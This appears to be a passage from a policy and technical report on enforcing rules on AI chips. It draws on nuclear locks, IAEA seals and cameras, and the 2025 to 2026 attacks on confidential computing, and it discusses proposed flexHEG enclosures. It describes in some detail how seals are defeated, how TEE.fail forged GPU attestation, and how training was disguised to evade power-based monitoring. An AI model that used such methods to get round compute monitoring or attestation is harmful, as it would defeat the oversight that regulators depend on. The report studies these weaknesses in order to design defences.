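The United States government owned the weapons, paid for the locks and decided who received the codes. Its officers sometimes resisted these controls, but nobody in the chain of command could sell a weapon or take one away to experiment on. The weapons were guarded, and a thief could expect soldiers to arrive soon. A PAL that delayed the thief by a few hours might therefore be enough, whereas the owner of an AI chip can work on it without that time pressure.

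The government could also use solutions that no chip buyer would accept. For example, PALs get their power from small generators that are heated by decaying plutonium-238 and last for many years with little maintenance. This avoids the battery problems of IBM's coprocessors, but nobody will put plutonium in millions of commercial accelerators.

No thief is publicly known to have captured an American nuclear weapon and tried to use it, so there is little evidence of how well PALs would withstand a determined holder. The nearest real case is Ukraine, which had thousands of Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, while Russia controlled the codes. Ukraine had capable engineers and physical possession of the weapons, which is roughly the position of a state that has bought locked AI chips. In 1994 it agreed to give them up. The codes probably made keeping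 the weapons less attractive, but so did diplomatic pressure and the expense of maintaining them, and it is unclear whether Ukraine's engineers could eventually have taken control.

Foreign buyers may also distrust a lock that someone else designed. The United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, and Bellovin reports that the Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". Pakistan later worried that American locks might contain a hidden kill switch, and buyers of AI chips with an off-switch would be right to suspect one.

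AI chips are easier to protect than nuclear weapons in one respect, because a limit on giant training runs can still work if some chips are compromised. A PAL has to work on every weapon, since one stolen bomb could destroy a city.

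## Seals and monitoring equipment in arms control

Arms-control treaties rely mainly on tamper evidence, because a government can put locks on its own nuclear weapons but is unlikely to let foreigners install a device that could disable its reactors. Inspectors attach seals and cameras, return to look for signs of interference, and leave any penalty to other governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the best-known system of this kind, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons.

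### Seals and cameras

A seal shows that someone has opened a container but does not prevent it. The inspector typically threads a wire through the container's lid and locks the wire's ends inside a small cap, so anyone who opens the lid has to cut the wire or open the cap. The IAEA has used a copper and brass version since the 1960s. To check it, an inspector examines the wire and the container, then cuts the wire and takes the cap to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the markings inside it with earlier records. A newer seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and is no larger than a coin. It has etched patterns that the inspector can check on the spot with a handheld reader.

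The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* describes two other kinds of seal, both of which use optical fibre. Closing a COBRA seal cuts some of the strands in a fibre cable at random. The inspector shines a light through the cable, photographs the resulting pattern and compares it with a new photograph at the next visit. An electronic seal sends pulses of light around a loop of fibre and records when the loop was opened and for how long. It detects tampering as it happens but does nothing beyond recording it.

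In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras. AI chips would need a much larger system. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Sealing every chip would take almost 800 times as many seals as the IAEA verified in 2023. Sealing each rack of 72 chips instead would take about 280,000 seals. Inspectors could check a sample, but someone would still have to attach all the seals.

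The cameras need stronger protection than the seals because they use secret keys to authenticate their pictures. A host who extracted a key could forge pictures that passed the check. The IAEA therefore puts the image sensor, critical electronics and keys in a core with an active tamper-indication mechanism, inside a housing that shows signs of interference.

Even a system based on evidence needs active protection for a few secrets. But the protected device is the inspectors' own camera, and its failure doesn't shut down the host's reactor. Such failures are also rare, with the IAEA reporting fewer than one per thousand uses of its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems in the year to June 2025.

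### Data that both sides can trust

A seismic sensor on another country's territory can detect underground nuclear tests, but the host controls the ground around it and the line that carries its data. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote a series of papers on how two governments that expect each other to cheat could both trust such a sensor.

The monitoring country fears that the host will replace the sensor's record of a test with one from a quiet day. Encrypting the data could prevent this, but the host then couldn't read the sensor's messages, which might contain intelligence about something else. If the host had an ordinary shared key to read the messages, it could also forge them.

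The solution is to authenticate the data without hiding it. The sensor sends its readings with a short code computed from the readings and a secret key. The host can read everything, but it can't compute the matching code for an altered reading. Each message also includes the time, so the host can't pass off an old recording as a new one.

If the monitoring country holds the key that authenticates the data, it can forge evidence of a nuclear test, and the host country can claim that real evidence was forged. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) proposed combining separate authentication channels, each contributed by a different party. A forgery would then need the cooperation of every party, including the one it was meant to harm, so the data could also convince other countries. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive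 test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended public-key authentication for treaties with many members. Each member can then check the data with a public key, which can't be used to forge it.

Simmons assumed that any cheating would involve manipulating the data, so his scheme doesn't protect against a host who opens the sensor and takes its key. The scheme also needs a secure enclosure.

The host also needs assurance that the equipment reveals no more than the treaty requires. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, call this "certification", and call the monitoring party's assurance that the measurements are true "authentication". In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe the same conflict for AI, where the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state less secure. They conclude that states can't yet verify rules on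 data-centre computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

Simmons's approach would suit a chip that sends short reports, such as a count of the operations it has performed, because the owner could read each one. It would help less if inspectors needed to see the model or its training data.

### What the seal tests found

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos that tested how easily seals could be defeated, and he later continued this work at Argonne National Laboratory. He defined defeating a seal as removing it and then resealing the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing. Johnston and Garcia reported in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that the team had defeated all 94 types of seal it had studied.

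*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that Johnston's team had studied 244 types of seal in detail and defeated every one with tools and supplies that almost anyone could get. The seals included electronic ones and some for nuclear use. For the fastest attack on each type, the median time was 43 seconds and the median cost of tools and supplies was $5. Attacking another seal of the same type typically cost 9 cents. The median time to devise the attack was 12 minutes, although learning to perform it well often took much longer.

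More expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat, with each extra dollar adding an average of 0.3 seconds.

These figures are for one well-practised person. The evidence that inspectors would have missed the tampering also varies in quality. The team confirmed only 7% of its 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with the seals' actual users or inspectors, and another 7% in informal tests. For about half, the users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, the team relied on its own judgement. Some of the attacks might have failed against an alert inspector, but even a much lower success rate would be worrying when attacks cost so little.

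Johnston's advice was mostly about using seals better. He found simple and inexpensive countermeasures to 60% of the attacks, usually changes in how people install and inspect the seal. For another 27%, countermeasures were feasible but harder or more expensive. He recommended teaching inspectors the weaknesses of the particular seal they use and letting them practise on samples that someone has already attacked. In *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (2006), Johnston adds that every seal can be defeated, that no seal is best for every purpose, and that manufacturers and users tend to greatly overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat.

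Johnston also proposed "anti-evidence" seals. An ordinary seal has to preserve the sign of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide or erase it. An anti-evidence seal starts with secret information showing that nobody has tampered with it, and erases that information when it detects an intrusion. The attacker then has nothing to hide and can't restore the erased information. Johnston's team built nearly two dozen prototypes of these seals. IBM's cards work on the same principle, since a card that has erased its private key can no longer prove that it is genuine.

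The IAEA has since begun replacing its metal cap seal and its main electronic seal, so the 2006 results don't apply directly to the new designs. Those results are still a good reason to have an independent team attack any proposed seal for AI chips before a treaty relies on it.

### How many chips to inspect

If the owner has altered a fraction *p* of the chips and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming they recognize every altered chip they examine. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is the 95% mentioned earlier.

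The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes the chance of selecting a defective item from the chance of identifying it as defective. To simplify calculations, inspectors often assume that a seal check never makes mistakes. If they miss an altered chip with probability *m*, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *m*))ⁿ

With *m* = 50%, the chance falls to about 78%, but the inspectors can make up for this by examining roughly twice as many chips. The table gives the sample size needed when 1% of the chips are altered. Its first three rows are the IAEA's usual low, medium and high verification levels.

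| Desired chance of discovery | Sample if inspectors miss nothing | Sample if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 45 |
| 50% | 69 | 139 |
| 90% | 230 | 460 |
| 95% | 299 | 598 |

This remedy works only if the misses are independent, as they might be if tired inspectors overlooked visible damage. A good method of defeating a seal could fool the inspectors every time. If there is a 50% chance that the owner has such a method, the chance of discovery with 300 chips is half of 95%, or about 48%, and no sample can raise it above 50%. Johnston's results make this the more worrying case, because an owner who has found a reliable attack can use it on every seal of the same type. Using two different kinds of seal would help, and the IAEA typically pairs COBRA seals with metal caps.

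Large samples also increase the risk of false accusations. If inspectors wrongly judged 1% of intact seals to be broken, an honest owner would have a 95% chance of at least one false finding in a sample of 300. The treaty would need a second, more careful test before anyone made an accusation.

### Whether evidence is enough

Ansari argued in 2026 for tamper evidence on the IAEA model instead of absolute tamper-proofing, with standards that depend on the attacker. For companies and well-funded non-state groups, breaking the rules should cost more than obeying them. For states with specialised laboratories, it is enough if an attack leaves evidence that someone can later find by inspecting chips, cutting some open or spotting inconsistencies in a register.

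Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from states, since a hidden change during design or manufacturing could affect an entire production run. In the sampling formula, *p* would then be 100%, so inspectors would need to check only one chip if they could recognise the change. If they couldn't, checking more chips would not help.

The case for tamper evidence is strongest against a covert adversary. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, points out that such an adversary loses if inspectors catch it once. In ordinary computer security, by contrast, the defender loses if one attack succeeds.

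Evidence is also easier for governments to accept. Ansari notes that the IAEA works with the consent of the countries it inspects and can't disable their facilities remotely. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors but only four include kill switches. Koopmanschap and Barten propose keeping every chip in a monitored facility and cutting power to the whole building as a last resort. They don't assess whether a government would allow this, and a government that had left the agreement could keep the power on.

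Seals and cameras can reveal a violation without stopping it, as happened in North Korea in December 2002. The IAEA (2002) reported that North Korea had removed the seals from a pond holding about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium. According to the IAEA, inspectors watched officials cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. The inspectors then had to leave the country. The monitoring alerted other governments to the violation almost immediately, but North Korea still announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

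Iran's break with its inspectors was more gradual. Under its 2015 nuclear deal, it accepted seals, cameras, sensors and daily inspections. Egypt Independent's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026), a CNN report, says Iran met its monitoring obligations until 2019, a year after the United States withdrew from the deal, but later disabled cameras and obstructed inspectors. The IAEA's board declared Iran non-compliant in June 2025 and reported it to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any penalty. Iran's ambassador blames military attacks for disrupting the monitoring, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by PressTV, the state broadcaster.

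In both cases, the evidence warned other governments, and the value of that warning depended on what they could do before the violator reached its goal. A country that seizes spent fuel still needs months or years to extract the plutonium and build a weapon. If a country left an AI agreement with working chips, it could start a forbidden training run the same day. The run might take months, but other governments would still have less time to act than in the nuclear case.

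Tamper response alone wouldn't stop a country that had left the agreement from using its chips, because it could keep running them without opening the enclosures. The chips would also need licences that expired, so that the owner eventually had to choose between losing the use of them and trying to break in. Tamper response would matter only if the owner tried to break in. Such a system could be enforced even against a government that had left the agreement, but that might make fewer governments willing to join.

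## The physical security of today's AI accelerators

Data-centre GPUs already contain some of the parts needed to enforce usage rules, including firmware checks and secret keys. Nvidia added confidential computing, the most elaborate of these protections, for customers who process sensitive data on machines that someone else may own. The designers therefore treated the machine's owner as a possible attacker, but mainly one who attacks through software.

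### What the chips contain

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) traces the protections in Nvidia's chips back to the V100, which checked that nobody had altered its firmware. The T4 also encrypted the firmware, so that attackers could not easily search it for flaws. The Ampere generation added a separate microcontroller that checks whether a firmware version is still valid. Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, added confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is working on it.

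*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the parts work together on Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. Nvidia permanently stores a key in the GPU by setting fuses on the chip. A fixed part of the chip called the root of trust uses this key to establish the GPU's identity. After secure boot has checked Nvidia's signature on the firmware, the hardware blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset.

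Confidential computing also depends on the server's main processor, or CPU. The customer's programs run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can share a server with others, and the CPU encrypts that machine's memory. Intel calls its version of this protection TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. To include a GPU, the server's operator first switches on the GPU's confidential mode. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared key, and the GPU provides an attestation report. The customer's programs can start only after the report passes the checks. From then on, the virtual machine and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange and add codes that expose altered or repeated messages, much like those in Simmons's seismic sensors.

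This lets a customer check a server, but it doesn't force the server's owner to do anything. An owner who leaves confidential mode off still has a fully working GPU. Full confidential mode also disables the H100's performance counters, because they could reveal what the customer is doing. Ansari notes that these counters measure arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, which a licence could in principle cap. But Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner, since Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can reach them.

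### Which attacks the makers exclude

Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" among the threats that confidential mode addresses and "sophisticated physical attacks" among those it does not. Their example of a basic attack is a device that listens in on the connections between chips, including the connection to the server's memory. But that memory belongs to the CPU, so its protection comes from Intel or AMD, and both companies exclude such attacks from the threats they cover. AMD told Goodin (2025, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*) that SEV-SNP can help against attacks on the memory of a switched-off machine, but not against tampering with the memory connection while a virtual machine is running.

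Buyers could easily miss these exclusions. Goodin found that Nvidia had elsewhere advertised protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers". He also found similarly confusing or false statements from well-known companies such as Microsoft and Meta, and from more than a dozen other organisations. A regulator would have to read the list of excluded threats before writing a rule that relied on these features.

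Nvidia's paper does not describe any sensor that detects opening or drilling, or any automatic response to it. The GPU destroys its temporary encryption keys when it resets or when the virtual machine ends, but it does this routinely, not in response to tampering. The key in its fuses is permanent, whereas IBM's 4758 kept its private key in memory that it could erase by cutting the power.

There appears to be no public evidence that any AI accelerator on sale has a tamper response. Petrie and Aarne describe the hardware security of existing devices as limited and treat a protective enclosure as something that someone would have to add. Nvidia's chips could contain an undisclosed sensor, but a regulator could not rely on one that nobody outside the company knew about. Nvidia publishes little about how its protections work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece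 the design together from scattered sources. Only the GPU's kernel module was open source, and the researchers could only speculate about some of the other components.

### The attacks of 2025

Researchers have broken server protections with physical attacks before. Tom's Hardware's *Another AMD Zen 'Secure Encrypted Virtualization' Vulnerability Demonstrated by Researchers* reports a voltage-fault attack on the security processor inside AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 3 chips. The attack let the researchers install their own firmware, which could decrypt the data of every virtual machine on the server.

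In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three cheaper attacks. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which it developed with the University of Birmingham. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University on SGX, an older Intel protection for individual programs. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later attack of the same name by researchers at the same two universities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected Intel processors. All three attacks require physical access to the server.

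| Attack | Products affected | Published equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors; AMD SEV | Under €50 | Sensitive data from protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

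TEE.fail matters most for AI chips because it also undermined GPU attestation. With a stolen Intel key, the researchers could make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. Nvidia's reports did not identify which virtual machine a GPU was serving, so the researchers could also present a genuine report from someone else's GPU as their own. They ran GPU workloads without protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation.

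None of the three attacks extracted a key from a GPU or got past a GPU's secure boot, so a licence check in the GPU's own firmware would have kept working. The attacks would have seriously undermined a rule that relied on attested reports, because a data centre could have sent a regulator convincing reports about work its chips were not doing. Someone with one stolen key can sign false reports that appear to come from any number of machines, much as pirates used one secret to unlock many pay-television cards.

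Estimates of an attack's difficulty can also be unreliable. Earlier research had put the cost of similar equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, and say that hobbyists could do the same. Their figure excludes the months of expert work that presumably went into the first success, but anyone repeating the attack would avoid most of that work. Under a scheme like ENISA's guide for smartcards, a chip that had earned points because attackers needed expensive equipment would lose those points once cheaper equipment was enough.

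### How the manufacturers responded

Intel and AMD replied that such attacks were outside the scope of their protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a bulletin that credits KU Leuven researchers among others, gives the same answer to a related attack. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls reduce the risk to GPUs and promised more details once the research was published.

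A software update would not solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption in its current CPUs by updating their microcode. The first version of SGX ran on personal computers and protected only a few hundred megabytes of memory, so Intel could use strong encryption. Servers may have to encrypt a terabyte or more, so the chipmakers chose a faster but weaker method. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fully protecting memory against physical attacks would significantly raise the total cost of owning a server.

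Manufacturers sometimes fix flaws that fall outside their threat models. In December 2025, for example, AMD began releasing updates against another physical attack on its security processor, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Such fixes are voluntary, and a law that relied on the hardware would probably have to require them.

For now, the main remedy is to keep servers in buildings that the customer trusts. Some services have begun to check where a server is, or to accept only particular CPUs that they know to be in secure places. This works for a customer such as a bank that trusts a large cloud company. It would not work for enforcing a rule on how chips are used, because the organisation that has to obey the rule owns the building.

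### Encrypted racks and a new software attack

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, reached the market in 2026, and Nvidia says production is ramping up to full scale. The main Rubin product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack that joins 72 GPUs and 36 Nvidia Vera CPUs into one machine. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip connection. Hopper left this traffic unencrypted even in confidential mode, while Blackwell encrypted it among up to eight GPUs. According to VentureBeat, the new rack encrypts every connection among its GPUs and CPUs and is the first to offer confidential computing at this scale.

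Encryption between GPUs is useful because a large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips constantly pass pieces of the work to each other. Someone who taps an encrypted link learns much less and can't easily alter the data without being noticed. Encryption seems to slow the chips only slightly, since Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims nearly the same speed as without it. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other cloud providers as adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

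The rack also has no Intel or AMD CPU, so a key stolen from one of their processors should be less useful for impersonating the rack. Nvidia's own CPU may still be vulnerable to an attack like TEE.fail, and there appears to be no published test of this. Nvidia also sells a smaller Rubin system with eight GPUs, which buyers can combine with x86 CPUs, the type that Intel and AMD make.

An encrypted link protects the data it carries but doesn't detect that someone has opened the rack. Nvidia has made the rack easier to open. Its trays have no cables, which makes assembly and servicing 18 times faster, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Data-centre operators want this speed, but they would lose much of that benefit if the enclosure destroyed its keys whenever someone removed a tray.

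Attestation also becomes harder as the machine grows. The programme of the 2026 Confidential Computing Summit lists a talk on how Nvidia plans to attest dozens of GPUs, CPUs and network switches as a single trusted system, and describes this as a challenge. TEE.fail shows that valid reports from individual parts are not enough if nobody can tell whether those parts belong to the same machine.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes another 2026 finding, a software attack on SEV-SNP called Fabricked that requires no physical access. It gives a malicious server operator full access to the memory of a protected virtual machine and can forge attestation reports. It succeeded every time in the researchers' tests. Tamper-responsive hardware would not have reacted to it, just as the mesh on IBM's card did not react to Bond and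 Clayton's commands.

### What a GPU's power use reveals

Like a smartcard, a GPU leaks information about its work through its power use and emissions. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites earlier work that used physical leakage to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and other work that reconstructed users' text. Leakage can also help someone check what a GPU is doing, which Gargiulo and Kulp tested in a study published in September.

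Researchers clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU and made 930 recordings, each five seconds long. The GPU ran 17 openly available language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, in both training and inference (using a finished model). It also ran 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting numbers and sitting idle. A program that learned from recordings of some of the models could classify recordings of other models as training, inference or non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55% of the time.

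Training stands out mainly because of the step that updates the model's parameters. Each round of training processes some data, calculates how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. Inference involves only the first of these steps. The update probably spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory while the arithmetic units have little to do, so the power drops briefly in a recognisable way. The sensor doesn't have to be especially fast to detect this, since accuracy was still about 95% with 256 times fewer measurements per second.

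Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, which produced another 680 recordings. They tested the program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, which hid small updates among long stretches of inference. Adding a rule based on the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%, although a check on separate recordings suggested that the rule would cause some false alarms.

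In the published examples, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A cheater would therefore need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many GPU-hours for the same amount of training, which is a deterrent even if the disguise works. Ansari had written in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion, and these results begin to fill that gap.

These results are still a long way from a working inspection system. All the recordings came from one GPU, and the largest training runs use many thousands. Every training recording also contained at least one complete update, but in a very large run the updates might be more than five seconds apart, so an inspector would need longer recordings. The inference tests covered only reading text, not the word-by-word writing that chatbots also do. An error rate of 3% is also high for continuous monitoring. A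 day contains 17,280 five-second periods, so a program with that error rate would misjudge about 500 of them for each GPU. An inspector would have to combine many recordings before accusing anyone, and this would help only if the program did not keep making the same mistake about the same workload.

The method's main advantage is that the sensor belongs to the inspector. A GPU can also report its own power use, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite a study by Rahman and Tajdari that detected training from such reports. But the reports pass through software that the owner controls, so the owner could replace them with old or invented ones. An external sensor avoids this problem, though it needs protection and probably continuous monitoring on site. Like the IAEA's cameras, it can observe use but not prevent it, so the chips would keep working if a government expelled the inspectors. Owners may also object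 that a sensor able to recognise training could reveal other things about their models.

### How far the existing features could carry a rule

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with new built-in protections would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on the new chips. Any rule that takes effect sooner would have to rely largely on the features described here.

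The existing features could support a reporting rule for companies that mostly intend to comply. Signed firmware stops employees from casually changing how a chip behaves, and attestation makes an honest report easier to check. A company that modified its servers would still risk its staff leaking the fact. But inspectors could not count on finding evidence themselves, because the Battering RAM attack can leave no trace, according to KU Leuven. They would need an independent check, such as power measurements, to compare with the reports.

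A firmware licence would be harder to defeat than a report, because the 2025 attacks did not affect the GPU's own secure boot. The licence might delay a smuggler or a small company with a few stolen chips. But the attack on AMD's older security processors shows that a voltage fault can defeat this kind of protection. There is little public evidence about how well Nvidia's GPUs would resist one.

The existing features would probably only delay a government or large company with thousands of chips and its own laboratory. Such an owner could spread the cost of discovering an attack over all its chips, and today's chips have no known tamper response that would make failed attempts expensive. A failed attempt might still damage a chip by accident, but the owner could often try again.

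## Proposed enclosures and off-switches for AI accelerators

Researchers have proposed two main ways to build usage rules into AI accelerators so that the owner can't easily remove them. FlexHEG seals the accelerator in an enclosure with a processor that checks the rules. The embedded off-switch spreads thousands of small locks across the chip and needs no enclosure. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete version of either.

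### The parts of flexHEG

FlexHEG stands for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", and the British research agency ARIA commissioned the main reports on it. The design has two parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the accelerator and checks its work against rules. The secure enclosure surrounds the processor and the accelerator so that the owner can't alter the processor or feed it false measurements.

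David Dalrymple, who devised the concept, had in mind devices that would enforce internationally agreed rules entirely by themselves, without any authority needing to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that early versions could not achieve this. A chip can't detect its user's intentions, and searching software for flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Governments would also be unwise to trust such hardware completely before it had been in wide use, so inspectors would have to visit, and they would need a list of owners and locations. The reports published in 2025 therefore use a broader definition than *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) and include devices that only report what the chip has done.

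Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be fast enough to recalculate samples of the accelerator's work, and suggest about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. The processor's design would be open source, so that rival governments could search it for back doors and check randomly chosen chips against it. Another safeguard would be to install three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority, so that one dishonest manufacturer could not decide the result.

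A processor that only monitors the accelerator from outside its data path might receive false readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. The interlock can inspect, encrypt or block whatever passes through it. It also depends little on the accelerator's internal design, so the same interlock might work with chips from several manufacturers.

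Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to add an interlock. The card already connects the accelerators to the rest of the data centre, and Amazon replaces Nvidia's cards with its own. But a cheating owner can also replace the card, so the enclosure would have to cover it as well. The card also doesn't carry the traffic between GPUs that NVLink joins directly, so the interlock would have to treat those GPUs as one unit.

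### One rule, from measurement to refusal

Suppose a rule limits each training run to 10²⁶ operations. A GPU that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,000 years to reach the limit alone, so the rule only works if many devices can keep a joint count. Petrie and Aarne describe how devices could do this.

At the start of a run, each accelerator is switched off and on to clear its memory. Its interlock then creates a new session number and sets that session's operation count to zero. The interlock adds to this count as the accelerator works. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock attaches a list of every session that could have contributed to the data, with the count for each. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own list and keeps the higher count where a session appears in both lists.

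The list prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. The correct total is 3,000. If the interlocks passed on only a running total, A would receive 3,000 and add its own 2,000 again. With a list, A's work appears once. A list for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, little compared with the gigabytes they normally exchange.

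The guarantee processor blocks any operation that would take the total above the limit. This does no damage, and the accelerator can still do other work that the rules allow.

An owner might try to get around the limit by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a new run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the interlock could require an auditor's approval for large inputs, or accept them only after a delay. With a three-month delay, splitting 10²⁷ operations across ten runs would add more than two years of waiting. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer could divide a system into several models and train each below the limit, but they expect the result to perform worse than a single large model.

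The least certain step is the initial measurement. The interlock doesn't detect each multiplication, so it has to estimate the count from the chip's performance counters, its instructions or its power use. The guarantee processor can recalculate a sample of the results, but this mainly shows that the accelerator did the work its owner declared. It is weaker evidence that the accelerator did nothing else.

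### Why erasing a key does not disable the chip

The refusal works only while the guarantee processor is intact and connected. If the owner breaks into the enclosure to remove the processor, the tamper response has to make the accelerator useless before they succeed.

IBM's cryptographic cards are useless without their keys because their purpose is to use those keys, but an accelerator's arithmetic circuits work just as well without an identity key. A chip that has lost this key can't sign reports or exchange encrypted data with intact flexHEG devices. That is a serious loss for a company that has to prove its compliance every month, but a government that had left a treaty could connect its opened chips to each other and stop sending reports.

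The response therefore has to remove or destroy something the arithmetic depends on. The table compares the options that Petrie and Aarne, Petrie and colleagues, and O'Gara and colleagues discuss.

| Response | What the manufacturer would have to do | What the owner would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the identity key | Store the key in erasable memory | A working accelerator that can't prove its identity |
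| Erase the start-up code or the key to the firmware | Make the chip depend on secret firmware and prevent leaks | Undamaged silicon that works again with a copy of the firmware |
| Erase calibration constants | Keep the constants only in erasable memory | Undamaged silicon that works again after recalibration |
| Change one-time circuit elements | Build the elements into the chip from the start | A chip that is permanently inoperable |
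| Apply excessive voltage | Little, since the circuit can go outside the main chip | Any parts that the surge did not damage |
| Destroy the chip with heat | Allow a reactive layer on the chip's surface | Any parts that the heat did not reach |

Even the simplest option would require changing today's Nvidia GPUs, because their identity keys are permanently set in fuses. Withholding firmware offers more protection, but only until someone leaks a copy. Calibration constants are settings that a chip needs for its connections to other components. If they differ from chip to chip, a leaked set would be less useful, but Petrie and Aarne note that someone with the tuning procedure could produce new ones.

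One-time elements would damage a chip permanently without heat or force. An antifuse, for example, starts as an open connection, and a high voltage permanently closes it. Designers could place thousands or millions of antifuses across the chip so that it works only if they are in a particular pattern. This looks like the best option for a future accelerator, but designers can't add it to existing chips.

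Mechanisms that disable a chip with excessive voltage or heat are easier to add later but harder to make both reliable and safe. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports mixed results from physically destroying an older Nvidia GPU, and leaves safe containment and transport certification for future work. A data-centre operator is unlikely to accept such a device near its staff without both.

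The response also has to be faster than the intruder. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a PUF cover can take seconds to derive its key, so a running chip would also need sensors that respond within milliseconds. They suggest using several sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't prevent it by disabling one component.

Petrie and colleagues would keep the sensors and the destructive circuit entirely separate from the guarantee processor. Otherwise, someone who found a flaw in the processor's software might be able to destroy a whole fleet of accelerators remotely.

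### Heat and cables

A Blackwell B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. All of it has to cross the enclosure, which can sit between the chip and its cooling plate or around both.

If it sits between them, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. The extra temperature difference across such a layer is

temperature difference = power × thickness / (conductivity × area)

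Suppose a plastic film 0.1 millimetres thick, with a thermal conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, covers 16 square centimetres of silicon. With 1,200 watts of heat passing through the film, the chip side would be about 375 °C hotter than the other side, which would destroy the chip. A ceramic layer of the same thickness that conducted heat 500 times as well would add less than 1 °C. The sensing covers that researchers have tested so far are mostly plastic film and copper, so designers could not simply place one over a GPU.

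If the enclosure also surrounds the cooling plate, air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the inside, and using radio waves to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, pipes could cross the boundary through a similar barrier. Or the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so no coolant would cross the boundary. Petrie and Aarne don't report testing any of these arrangements.

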